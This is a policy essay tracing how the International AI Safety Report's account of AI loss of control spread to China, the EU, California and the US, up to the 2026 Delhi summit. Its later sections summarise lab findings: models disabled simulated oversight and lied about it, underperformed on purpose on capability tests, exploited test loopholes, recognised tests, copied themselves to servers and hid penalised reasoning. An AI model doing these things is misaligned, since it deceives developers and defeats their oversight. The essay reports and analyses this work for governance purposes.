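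Even an exact match would have proved little, because the Safety Report's categories were not original. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, had divided AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks in 2019. Anyone who sorts dangers by whether someone intended the harm, the machine failed or society changed around the machine will arrive at similar categories.

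One closer match comes from testing rather than law. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body attached to the government, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the tests as covering "malfunction risks", such as faulty code, and "misuse risks", such as writing malware. A member of Concordia AI's staff had helped to write the Safety Report, so these terms may be the newsletter's rather than the academy's. The tests also did not cover loss of control. They may be the tracking work that the Brookings participants had in mind.

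### A Chinese definition without the report

A glossary entry published in December 2025 by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) shows how little the Safety Report's vocabulary had spread. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the entry, on "loss of control", in Chinese and English. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) states that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. Li built one from Framework 2.0 and a white paper on AI agents. He did not use the Safety Report, although Britain had published the report's executive summary in Chinese and two Tsinghua professors had advised its writers.

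His definition is much broader than Bengio's. Under it, a system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with human objectives or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. A chatbot that ignores an instruction would meet the first condition, whereas the Safety Report would call that misalignment at most. The entry also includes terrorists gaining knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons from AI, because Framework 2.0 uses the same Chinese word for losing control of that knowledge.

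Li also suggested borrowing a distinction from international law. Under that distinction, a state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds the group and helps plan its operations, and "effective control" if it ordered a specific act. Applied to AI, this would separate a company that supervises a system in general from one that directs each of the system's actions. The idea is useful, and the Safety Report contains nothing similar.

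Li was not writing for the government, but a negotiator who relied on his entry could agree with an American that "loss of control" was serious and mean a leak of weapons knowledge by it. A shared phrase in translation is not enough to pass the second test, which is whether the two governments say the same thing in substance.

The second edition of the Safety Report later cited Framework 2.0, and China Daily reported approvingly that the report had highlighted it.

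### Europe had the idea already

The European Union put loss of control into its rules in 2025, though its legislators had taken up the idea earlier. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An explanatory passage in the Act gives examples of these risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit and five months before the interim report.

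The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. *Safety and Security Framework*, a model document that the testing organisation METR based on the code's third draft, lists the four risks that signatories must address: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The final code kept all four.

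This list departs from the Safety Report's three categories and looks more like the lists in AI companies' own safety policies, which METR used as its second source. The clearest link to the Safety Report is Bengio, whom the Commission had appointed as one of the independent chairs of the drafting. He was chairing two texts on the same subject at the same time, so one probably influenced the other. But his dual role is weaker evidence than a citation, and it does not show that the Commission relied on any particular finding.

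OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused. So several leading American companies promised the EU that they would assess their models for loss of control in the same summer that Lutnick left the subject off his list.

### California's advisers read it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an ambitious bill on AI safety in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Cuéllar and Mustafa Suleyman had both signed the 2023 proposal for an international panel on AI safety. Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the group's report, had also helped write the Safety Report.

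The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. The California Report cited the Safety Report and used the same division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This is the clearest case of a public authority's advisers both citing the Safety Report and borrowing from it. The group also went beyond the Safety Report's findings, writing in the final version that the evidence on loss of control had grown since the March draft because AI companies had published new test results.

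Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report four kinds of serious incident to the state.

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
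2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

The fourth is unusual because the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. The International AI Safety Report had described this behaviour as mostly confined to artificial experiments, and the requirement gives the state a way to find out whether that is still true. Collecting such evidence is a reasonable course for a government that cannot wait for proof and does not want to legislate on speculation.

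Tanner and colleagues record that the law's reporting rules draw on both the state report and the Safety Report. The state report's role is easy to confirm, because legislators name the state's working group in the opening of SB 53 and credit it with sound principles. They do not name the Safety Report there, so its influence probably came through the working group. Such indirect use is still a form of reliance, even if legislators never learn where a finding came from.

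But California does not set American foreign policy, and the federal government opposed state laws like SB 53. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Chinese officials therefore could not take SB 53 as a sign of the federal government's views.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than a hundred AI researchers to agree on what safety research the world most needed. The planning committee included Bengio, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of the meeting in May and "builds on the International AI Safety Report", according to its abstract.

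The participants largely accepted the risks as Bengio's team had described them and sorted the research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, measuring the risks of finished systems, and monitoring systems in use and intervening when needed. They wanted several layers of defence, so that a failure in one would not be fatal. They also looked for topics on which competitors would gain from sharing results. Companies or states racing to build better systems, for example, can still all want a reliable way to switch them off.

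At this meeting, the Safety Report did what its supporters had hoped. Chinese and American scientists both started from its account of the evidence and went on to discuss what to study next, without first having to agree on how likely a catastrophe was. They attended as experts, however, and no government had to approve the resulting text. Singapore's is the only government that can be said to have used the Safety Report here, since it convened the meeting and published the result.

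The abstract also describes the Safety Report as "backed by 33 governments". The British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists 33 "countries and intergovernmental organisations", made up of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The error is small, but like the word "mandated" in the British press release, it makes the official support sound firmer than it was.

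### Xi and Trump in South Korea

On 30 October 2025, Xi and Trump met in South Korea for the first time in Trump's second term. According to Concordia AI, Xi said the two countries had good prospects for cooperation in AI and other fields. The American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, and both governments' summaries dealt mostly with trade. Concordia AI thought Xi might want to revive the official dialogue on AI, which had last met in Geneva in May 2024.

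## The second report on loss of control, February 2026

Bengio could add only a short note on OpenAI's o3 results to the first full edition because they reached him late. To keep up better with new results, his team published Key Updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025, before the second edition, according to PR Newswire.

Models like o3 work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2025 nobody knew how much this would matter, and by October millions of people used such models every day. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio and the second edition's lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worried that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose their sense of how fast AI is improving. For example, in January the best agents could finish, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that would take a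 person about 40 minutes, and by August they could do the same with tasks of more than two hours. A yearly report that gave the January figure would have been too low by a factor of about three by August.

The measure somewhat overstates the agents' abilities, because the test tasks are tidier than real work. The First Key Update, published by the UK government, reported that the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic simulation of customer service, and 30% of tasks in a simulated software firm.

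The second International AI Safety Report added only a short passage on controlling AI systems, but that passage contained the most important news on loss of control since January. Some models could tell when they were being tested and change their behaviour, for example by performing below their ability. This would make it harder for developers to predict how a model would behave after release, which might make loss of control more likely. The report noted that this evidence came from a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories, and that other research had found such abilities still too crude to cause harm in real use.

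In January, the idea that a system might behave well only while people watched had been largely theoretical. By October, researchers had observed one part of it, the ability to recognise a test. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding dangerous aims, so the October findings gave more reason to doubt the tests than to believe that the models had such aims.

In November, the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* covered safeguards and did not reassess the risk of loss of control. It described how developers can monitor a system's inputs, internal computations, written reasoning and outputs, though each method has weaknesses. For example, a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to conceal that reasoning and still produce the unwanted result. Agents are harder to oversee because they act quickly and in complex environments, so some developers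 had begun to require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts.

The writers also counted at least 12 companies with published plans for testing and controlling their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Most of these companies are American and none is Chinese. The writers' examples of new frameworks from governments and international bodies included China's Framework 2.0, the EU's code of practice and a G7 reporting scheme, but nothing from the American federal government. The American commitments in the report therefore came mostly from companies and the Chinese ones mostly from the state, which makes them awkward to compare.

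### A narrower report

Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this. The evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful review is most useful there. They also wanted to complement the separate UN scientific panel set up by the General Assembly, which could consider the broader effects of AI on society. This arrangement is close to the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024.

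Pouget and colleagues had also warned that a narrow report could frustrate some countries, and there is a small sign of this in the second edition. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, asks for fair access to computing power and data, which is not one of the report's subjects. But a narrower report leaves more room for the risks that could matter most to the United States and China. The section on loss of control is about eight pages long, two fewer than in the first edition, but it is now the longest of the eight sections on risks.

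The second report's section on loss of control deals almost entirely with active loss of control. The report mentions passive loss of control in a footnote and refers readers to a section on human autonomy, whose main findings concern individuals, such as people who stop thinking critically or grow attached to AI companions. The report therefore contains little about governments and armies handing decisions over to AI, a gap the first edition also had.

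### Forecasts and four possible futures

The first edition described future progress only as slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The second used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD to make the possibilities more concrete.

At an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the October article used, the best agents could do software tasks that take a person about half an hour. The length of task they could do had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and tasks of several days by 2030.

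Other figures are forecasters' judgements. One is the probability that AI will speed up AI research so much that six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, will fit into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled at predicting events in many fields, gave 8%. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% for a scenario in which AI already did better than human researchers on month-long projects.

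Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, worked out the OECD's four scenarios. Each has a historical parallel.

- Progress stalls. In 2030, AI systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need a lot of help. Passenger aircraft stopped getting much faster after about 1960 in a similar way.
- Progress slows. AI systems are useful assistants that can work with a computer and correct some of their own errors, but they struggle to learn new skills. The parallel is the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed once researchers had found the easy ones.
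- Progress continues. AI systems can do many professional tasks that take a person a month, with only general directions. The parallel is the decades in which computer chips doubled their power about every two years.
- Progress accelerates. AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work, pursue broad goals on their own and revise those goals when circumstances change. The cost and speed of reading DNA improved this dramatically after 2000.

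Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. An official can still pick the one that suits the policy he already has, but he at least has to say what he expects in terms that can turn out to be wrong, such as "no AI system will do a month of professional work by 2030" rather than "progress will slow."

The writers missed an opportunity by not connecting the scenarios to loss of control. In January 2025 they had written that AI was unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within the next several years unless progress was extremely rapid. The second edition says only that the timing remains uncertain, though a reader can partly infer a similar estimate from the scenarios. If progress stalls, agents will still need too much help to escape anybody's control for long. In the third and fourth scenarios, they mostly no longer need that help, and much more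 depends on how the systems tend to behave and where people use them.

### What a system would have to be able to do

According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control of AI systems only if the systems had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity to do so. The first edition listed only capabilities and their use as conditions, and treated deployment mainly as a factor in how capable a system would have to be.

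They also changed the definition slightly. Loss of control now means that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", although the executive summary keeps the older phrase about there being no clear path to it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that even the Safety Report and the EU's code of practice disagreed, since the code did not imply that control was gone for good. They proposed three categories: minor deviations; "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. With the words "extremely costly", the Safety Report's definition now seems to include the bounded kind. That probably helps in diplomacy, because an official can plan for a very expensive accident without having to believe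 that AI could cause human extinction.

The report now lists seven relevant capabilities instead of ten. It replaces "scheming" with "oversight evasion", which sounds less like a human motive, and drops cyberattacks, AI development and general research from the list, though it discusses the first two elsewhere in the section. The evidence falls into three groups.

The strongest evidence is about models undermining oversight. In laboratory experiments, models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done, in some cases after researchers had told them to achieve a goal at all costs. Some have scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Others have found loopholes that let them score well without doing the intended task. In a less serious case, an AI playing a game with people explained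 its silence by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend.

The second group concerns working alone for a long time, which a system would probably have to do to stay out of control. The evidence here was much more reassuring. Agents lost track of long tasks and handled surprises badly, and even a pop-up advertisement could derail one. Success rates fell from 50% on tasks of around two and a half hours to below 25% on tasks of four hours.

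The third is persistence, a system's ability to keep running when people try to shut it down. Models did well on some of the steps needed to copy themselves and failed on others. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented code to a model as its own, and the model copied it to new servers when it had the opportunity. According to the report, models are still far from being able to survive determined efforts to stop them.

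To cause a loss of control, a system would need several of these abilities together, over a long period and outside the laboratory. Abilities shown separately may not work in combination, so there was good reason not to treat the separate results as proof of danger. But those results could also lead readers to underestimate the danger. If difficulty with long tasks were the main thing holding agents back, progress on that one ability could suddenly make several of the others matter.

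### Whether it would use those abilities

Bengio and colleagues repeat the first edition's point that a person could instruct an AI system to undermine control, and they add a new motive. People who have become emotionally attached to AI systems might want to free them from restrictions. Nobody knows how common such people are or whether they could succeed.

Most of the concern is still about misalignment, where the second edition relies more on experiments than the first did. The section omits the first edition's mathematical argument about power-seeking and includes more observations of trained models. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Early evidence also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit such weaknesses in their training.

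This change removes an easy objection for sceptics, who had questioned the assumptions behind the mathematics. It also fits Bengio's comment to Transformer, when the second edition came out, that "we can't be in total denial" now that some evidence exists.

The experiments are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it tends to do. If researchers tell a model to reach a goal at all costs and it interferes with oversight, they have learned that it can interfere. The result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave under an ordinary instruction, because a sceptic can say that it was obeying. The cases in which models exploited loopholes in their tests without such an instruction are more relevant to propensity, though the aim was only a better score. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that it is unclear whether today's misbehaviour foreshadows anything worse.

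### Where people put it

The third condition depends on decisions people make about a system after building it. Bengio and colleagues divide this condition into three factors.

1. Criticality is how important the things are that the system interacts with. Power grids, financial systems and cloud computing are critical, and a shop's help page is not.
2. Access is the set of channels through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, software tools or conversations with many users.
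3. Permissions are the actions that people have authorised, such as running code, making payments or opening accounts.

The same model can therefore be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to start new machines and copy itself to them, but a customer service chatbot would have no way to do this.

A few months earlier, Charlotte Stix and colleagues had built a plan for governments on nearly the same three factors. Stix, of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, also helped to write the second edition. She and her colleagues argued mainly that nobody understands capabilities and propensities well enough yet, but that a government can control deployment without understanding either. It can ask whether a system needs a particular tool for its task, restrict permissions to the minimum,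 and check whether a failure in one system would spread to others. Engineers already restrict permissions this way in computer security.

For rival states, this is probably the most useful addition in the second edition. An American official who thinks misalignment is a fantasy could still refuse to let an AI system run a power station unsupervised because the system makes mistakes. A Chinese official could make the same rule for a different reason, and neither would have to trust the other's account of the risk. Biden and Xi had in effect already agreed on one such rule when they said people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

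One of the approach's two weaknesses is competition. Companies and governments gain from giving AI systems more access and more important work, and limits on either can be expensive. Stix and colleagues expected these pressures to lead society into a "state of vulnerability", in which some advanced system has everything it would need to cause a disaster except a trigger. They thought an ordinary malfunction could be that trigger, even if researchers had solved misalignment.

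The other weakness is that the three conditions are not fully separate. A highly capable system might persuade a user to give it more permissions, or obtain access that nobody meant to grant. Bengio and colleagues allow for this when they refer to environments where systems "have or can gain" access. Limits on deployment are therefore most reliable for less capable systems, where they are least needed. They are still worth having, because governments can impose them now and they also reduce the damage from ordinary failures.

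### What the experts disagree about

All three editions explain why experts are so divided over loss of control. The interim edition points to the lack of an agreed method for judging its likelihood, and the January 2025 edition points to the difficulty of interpreting the evidence. The 2026 edition traces the disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

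A government can learn much more from this than from a range of opinion. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of losing control by some date at 4%. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will gain the capabilities, a 10% chance that such systems would use those capabilities against people, and a 50% chance that somebody would then give the systems the opportunity. These multiply to 4%. The second adviser reverses the first two figures, with 10% for capabilities and 80% for harmful use, and keeps the third at 50%.

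Both advisers estimate 4%, so a list of opinions would show them in complete agreement. But if agents improved so much that nobody doubted their capabilities, the first adviser's estimate would rise to 5% and the second's to 40%. To anticipate this difference and know which news to watch for, a minister would have to ask about each condition, not only the total.

The numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues give none of their own. They also do not say how many experts disagree about each condition, or cite a survey showing that these three disagreements explain the split. Their explanation is reasonable, but it is their own reading of the debate, and it does not cover every argument. Some sceptics think AI systems will never become capable enough, which fits the first condition, but others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues discuss monitoring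 alongside the three conditions but do not include it as one of them.

A government that wants to do nothing could also use the three conditions as an excuse, since all of them have to hold and it only needs to declare one implausible. But it would at least have to choose one, and others could then ask for its evidence.

The International AI Safety Report cannot identify when any of the three conditions is close to being met, which makes them less useful to negotiators than they could be. It lists among the gaps in the evidence the lack of detailed models of how loss of control might happen and of any agreed threshold at which safeguards should become mandatory. Two governments could therefore accept the whole section and still not know when they should act.

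### The verdict in three editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that the risk of losing control over known systems "appears negligible". The edition that the UK government published in January 2025 stated that existing systems could not undermine human control. The 2026 report is still reassuring, but it includes much more about what the systems can do.

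| Edition | Current systems | Relevant capabilities | Experts on future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | No significant risk | Very limited | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe |
| January 2025 | Unable to undermine human control | "Modest" advances, rudimentary forms | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe |
| February 2026 | Unable to cause loss of control | Early signs, with better planning and evasion of oversight in tests | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention given the severity |

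The 2026 report does not explain the change in the last column. The first two editions said that some experts considered loss of control likely. The 2026 edition no longer lists that group separately, and contrasts only experts who find such scenarios implausible with experts who think they merit attention. This is probably a simplification, since the report still cites people who find human extinction plausible. But a government that compared the summaries could wrongly conclude that the most worried experts had changed their minds.

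The 2026 report also states its verdict on current systems directly, without attributing it to expert agreement. The 2024 report had cited broad agreement among experts, and the 2025 report had cited agreement without calling it broad. Nothing in the 2026 section suggests that experts had begun to dispute the verdict.

The more important change is that the tests behind the verdict have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now regularly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until a model is in use. Tests are a large part of the evidence that current systems lack those capabilities. The verdict has other support, though, because agents also failed at long tasks in ordinary use, where they had no obvious reason to hide their abilities. A system that cannot finish a day's work is unlikely to outwit its developers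 for months, but this reassurance will weaken as agents improve.

The evidence also comes disproportionately from one side of the rivalry. The test results reproduced in the section are for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although the edition lists several Chinese systems elsewhere. Officials in Beijing who wanted to know whether Chinese models behaved the same way would have learned little from them. Similar tests on Chinese models, ideally by Chinese researchers, would have made the section much more useful as a shared baseline.

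Bengio told Transformer, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that he became more optimistic about cooperation as the evidence of risk grew, because each country has an interest in having the others follow some rules. That is plausible if both sides find the evidence convincing. It is less clear what happens if one government concludes from the same experiments that AI systems are dangerous, and the other concludes that its rival's companies are careless.

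The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its claims about what agents could not yet do are current only to that date. Bengio and colleagues call long autonomous operation "not yet feasible" in a subheading, but note just below it that the length of agents' tasks had been doubling every seven months. Agents have improved considerably since then, and the writers finished their review before the incidents of 2026.

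## The American refusal and the Delhi summit, February 2026

The United States did not back the second edition. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out on 3 February 2026, and said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which had held the American seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

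No American official appears to have explained the decision since. The closest explanation came in June, when a State Department official said that the United States opposed global AI standards but saw some value in coordinating on real-world harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The Safety Report sets no standards, so the remark does little to explain the decision.

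### What there was to decline

Governments do not sign or approve the Safety Report, so the word "sign" is slightly misleading. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy or regulatory approach.

The United States could withhold only its own name and its nominee's. Still, a place on the panel means a little more than the phrase "technical feedback" suggests. The recommended citation for the 2026 edition lists all 32 nominees among the authors, so a government that stays on the list will have its representative cited as an author of a report whose content the writers decide. The disclaimer had also become slightly weaker, changing from "does not represent" the views of the supporting governments in January 2025 to "does not necessarily represent" them in 2026. There is no evidence that this change played any part in the American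 refusal.

Under the rules Britain published in 2024, a panel member who objected to a passage could ask for a note recording the disagreement. Leaving the list is an odd way to object, since the passage stays in the report and readers never learn which one it was.

### Three panel lists compared

The UK government listed nominees from the same 30 countries in January and July 2025, along with nominees from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 2026 edition lists nominees from all of these except the United States.

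Twenty-three countries kept the same nominee throughout: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The EU and the UN also kept theirs. The other seats changed as follows.

| Seat | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
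|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Saif Khan | Abby Warren | Not on the list |
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Vacant | Liming Zhu |
| Philippines | Dominic Ligot | Vacant | New nominee |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | New nominee |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | New nominee |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
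| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |

In July 2025 the UK government kept Australia and the Philippines on the list and marked them as awaiting a nomination. A country could evidently keep its place after losing its nominee, so staff turnover in Washington would not by itself explain the American absence. This is consistent with Bengio's account of a deliberate decision.

The United States probably left the panel late. Both Key Updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from October and November, still listed 30 countries on the panel. Unless the November update repeated an outdated figure, the number fell between 25 November 2025 and 3 February 2026, when American officials would have had drafts to read.

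### How 29 countries became "over 30"

Many descriptions of the second edition make the panel sound larger than it was. In the abstract, Bengio and colleagues count 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, which makes 32 nominees. On the opening pages they combine the two groups as "over 30 countries and international organisations", and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report used nearly the same words in its press release. The phrase is accurate only because it includes the organisations.

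Others shortened the description. The University of Cambridge, announcing that one of its doctoral students had helped write the report, described contributors from "more than 30 countries" and left out the organisations. That could be true of the writers' nationalities, but a reader could easily take the figure for the number of governments involved.

The combined figure also obscures the American departure, because "over 30" describes both the 33 nominees of the first edition and the 32 of the second. Someone who read only the executive summary would not learn that a country had left. Nothing suggests that Bengio's team meant to conceal anything, since the list of countries is on the same page.

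### China stays

China's nominee was still Yi Zeng, who had held the seat since the panel began. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University remained senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing was again one of the writers.

The American government did not back the second edition, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed it. OpenAI had not reviewed the first edition. No major Chinese developer reviewed the second edition, although the Chinese government backed it. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that had reviewed the first edition, is not on the list of reviewers for the second.

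Chinese responses to the report were friendly but rather thin. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, covers a Washington seminar on the report. It emphasises the need for international coordination and dwells on the report's passages about China, such as those stating that China produced 24.2% of the notable models of 2024 and that 17 Chinese companies had made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. It describes the 100 or more contributors as "nominated or supported" by governments and international organisations, although those bodies had nominated only 32 of them.

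Xu mentions neither loss of control nor the American refusal. Omitting the refusal is a little surprising, because a state newspaper could have used it to present China as the more responsible power. Perhaps the editors preferred a story about cooperation, or nobody at the seminar raised the refusal. Three days after the report's release, the same newspaper had covered the nomination of two Chinese scientists to the UN scientific panel (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*).

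The academic response was smaller still. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, Liu and Yuan (2026), both research assistants, introduced the edition to readers of Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai and asked whether the world had become safer over the past year or now faced a more complicated situation. Neither their notice nor Xu's article reports what any Chinese ministry thought of the findings.

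### The Delhi declaration

Governments met in New Delhi on 19 February for the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The first summit was a closed meeting about risks. India let in 300,000 people, and the event was more a trade show than a policy conference, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Bengio presented the Safety Report there.

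Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected, and that both the United States and China endorsed it. At first, 86 countries and two international organisations supported it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Three more countries joined within days, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

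The declaration, given in full in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is mostly about wider access to AI, skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and economic growth. It does not name the Safety Report or mention AI systems escaping human control, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. In one short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks", and mention a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. The closest they come to asking for a scientific assessment is saying that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better.

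Of the 29 countries with a nominee on the panel, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list of governments that endorsed this text. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose department announced the endorsements, had written a foreword to the Safety Report in which he praised its treatment of dangerous capability thresholds and called safety and security critical priorities. Less than three weeks later, his government hosted a summit that ended with no mention of the report.

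This was the first declaration in the series since Bletchley Park that both China and the United States endorsed. China did not adopt the ministers' statement in Seoul, and the United States refused the one in Paris. The Delhi text, however, left out the danger that had brought them to Bletchley Park. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that it required little of anyone. The declaration does not name the report, so it fails the test of a joint text that does. The omission does not show that either government objected to naming the report, because no account of the negotiations records whether anyone proposed it.

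### What the Americans said in Delhi

Michael Kratsios led the American delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. The Commerce Department, which had declined to explain itself to the press, therefore sent a senior official to the summit where Bengio was presenting the report.

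In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) mentioned neither Bengio nor the report. He welcomed the change in the summits' theme from safety to action to impact, but suspected it was mostly cosmetic, because too many international meetings, such as a UN dialogue on AI governance, still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had left undeveloped for decades. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" discourages competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

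Kratsios did worry about control, but his worry was nearly the reverse of Bengio's. He said that obsessions with risk become excuses for centralisation and increase the danger that somebody will use AI for "tyrannical control". In his account, the people to worry about are the officials who regulate AI in the name of safety. A government could share both worries, but Kratsios spoke only about his own.

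Kratsios spent most of the speech promoting American AI to other countries. He announced new financing for countries that buy it, a programme to include their leading companies in the export packages, and a volunteer corps under the Peace Corps to help them use it. He called the United States the only AI superpower willing and able to help others become independent, and hinted that rivals' breakthroughs owed a good deal to American work. He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents, intended to make them secure and give the public confidence in them. Depending on what the standards cover, they could matter for loss of control, since an agent's permissions affect how much damage it can do.

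### Why the United States left

American officials may have disliked the content. They read drafts and then withdrew, as one would expect if the writers had rejected their comments. But the second edition should have suited the Trump administration better than the first. Kratsios called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and Bengio's team had just dropped environmental damage and bias from the report. The second edition kept cyberattacks and biological weapons, both of which were on Howard Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks, and concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control. If the officials objected to a particular section, it was most likely loss of control, the effects of AI on jobs, or the chapters on how companies and governments manage risk.

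A general retreat from international bodies is easier to document. The United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January, and Nextgov reports that Trump had ordered officials to withdraw from several other bodies. The American name seems to have disappeared from the panel during the same winter, which fits this explanation. But the Commerce Department's testing centre still convened an international network of AI safety institutes, according to Brookings, and the administration endorsed the Delhi declaration less than three weeks after the report came out.

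The explanation closest to the administration's own words is that it opposes global governance of AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI", Kratsios said in Delhi. According to Nextgov, the White House is concerned that adversaries such as Russia and China could shape global standards. Taken literally, an objection to global governance does not apply to the report, which governs nothing and recommends nothing. Kratsios also advised countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. That phrase fairly describes a place on the panel list, but it applies equally to the Delhi declaration, which he did not reject and which China and Russia both endorsed.

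Brookings takes the Delhi endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding. That seems right about Delhi, but it makes the refusal of the Safety Report harder to understand, because backing the report was also voluntary and non-binding. The two texts differ in subject. The Delhi declaration encourages countries to adopt AI, which helps sell American products, whereas the Safety Report describes the risks.

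A preference for the first kind of message would explain both decisions. It explains the refusal in Paris less well, because the Paris statement also dealt mostly with access and development. Its signatories, however, supported a scientific panel at the UN.

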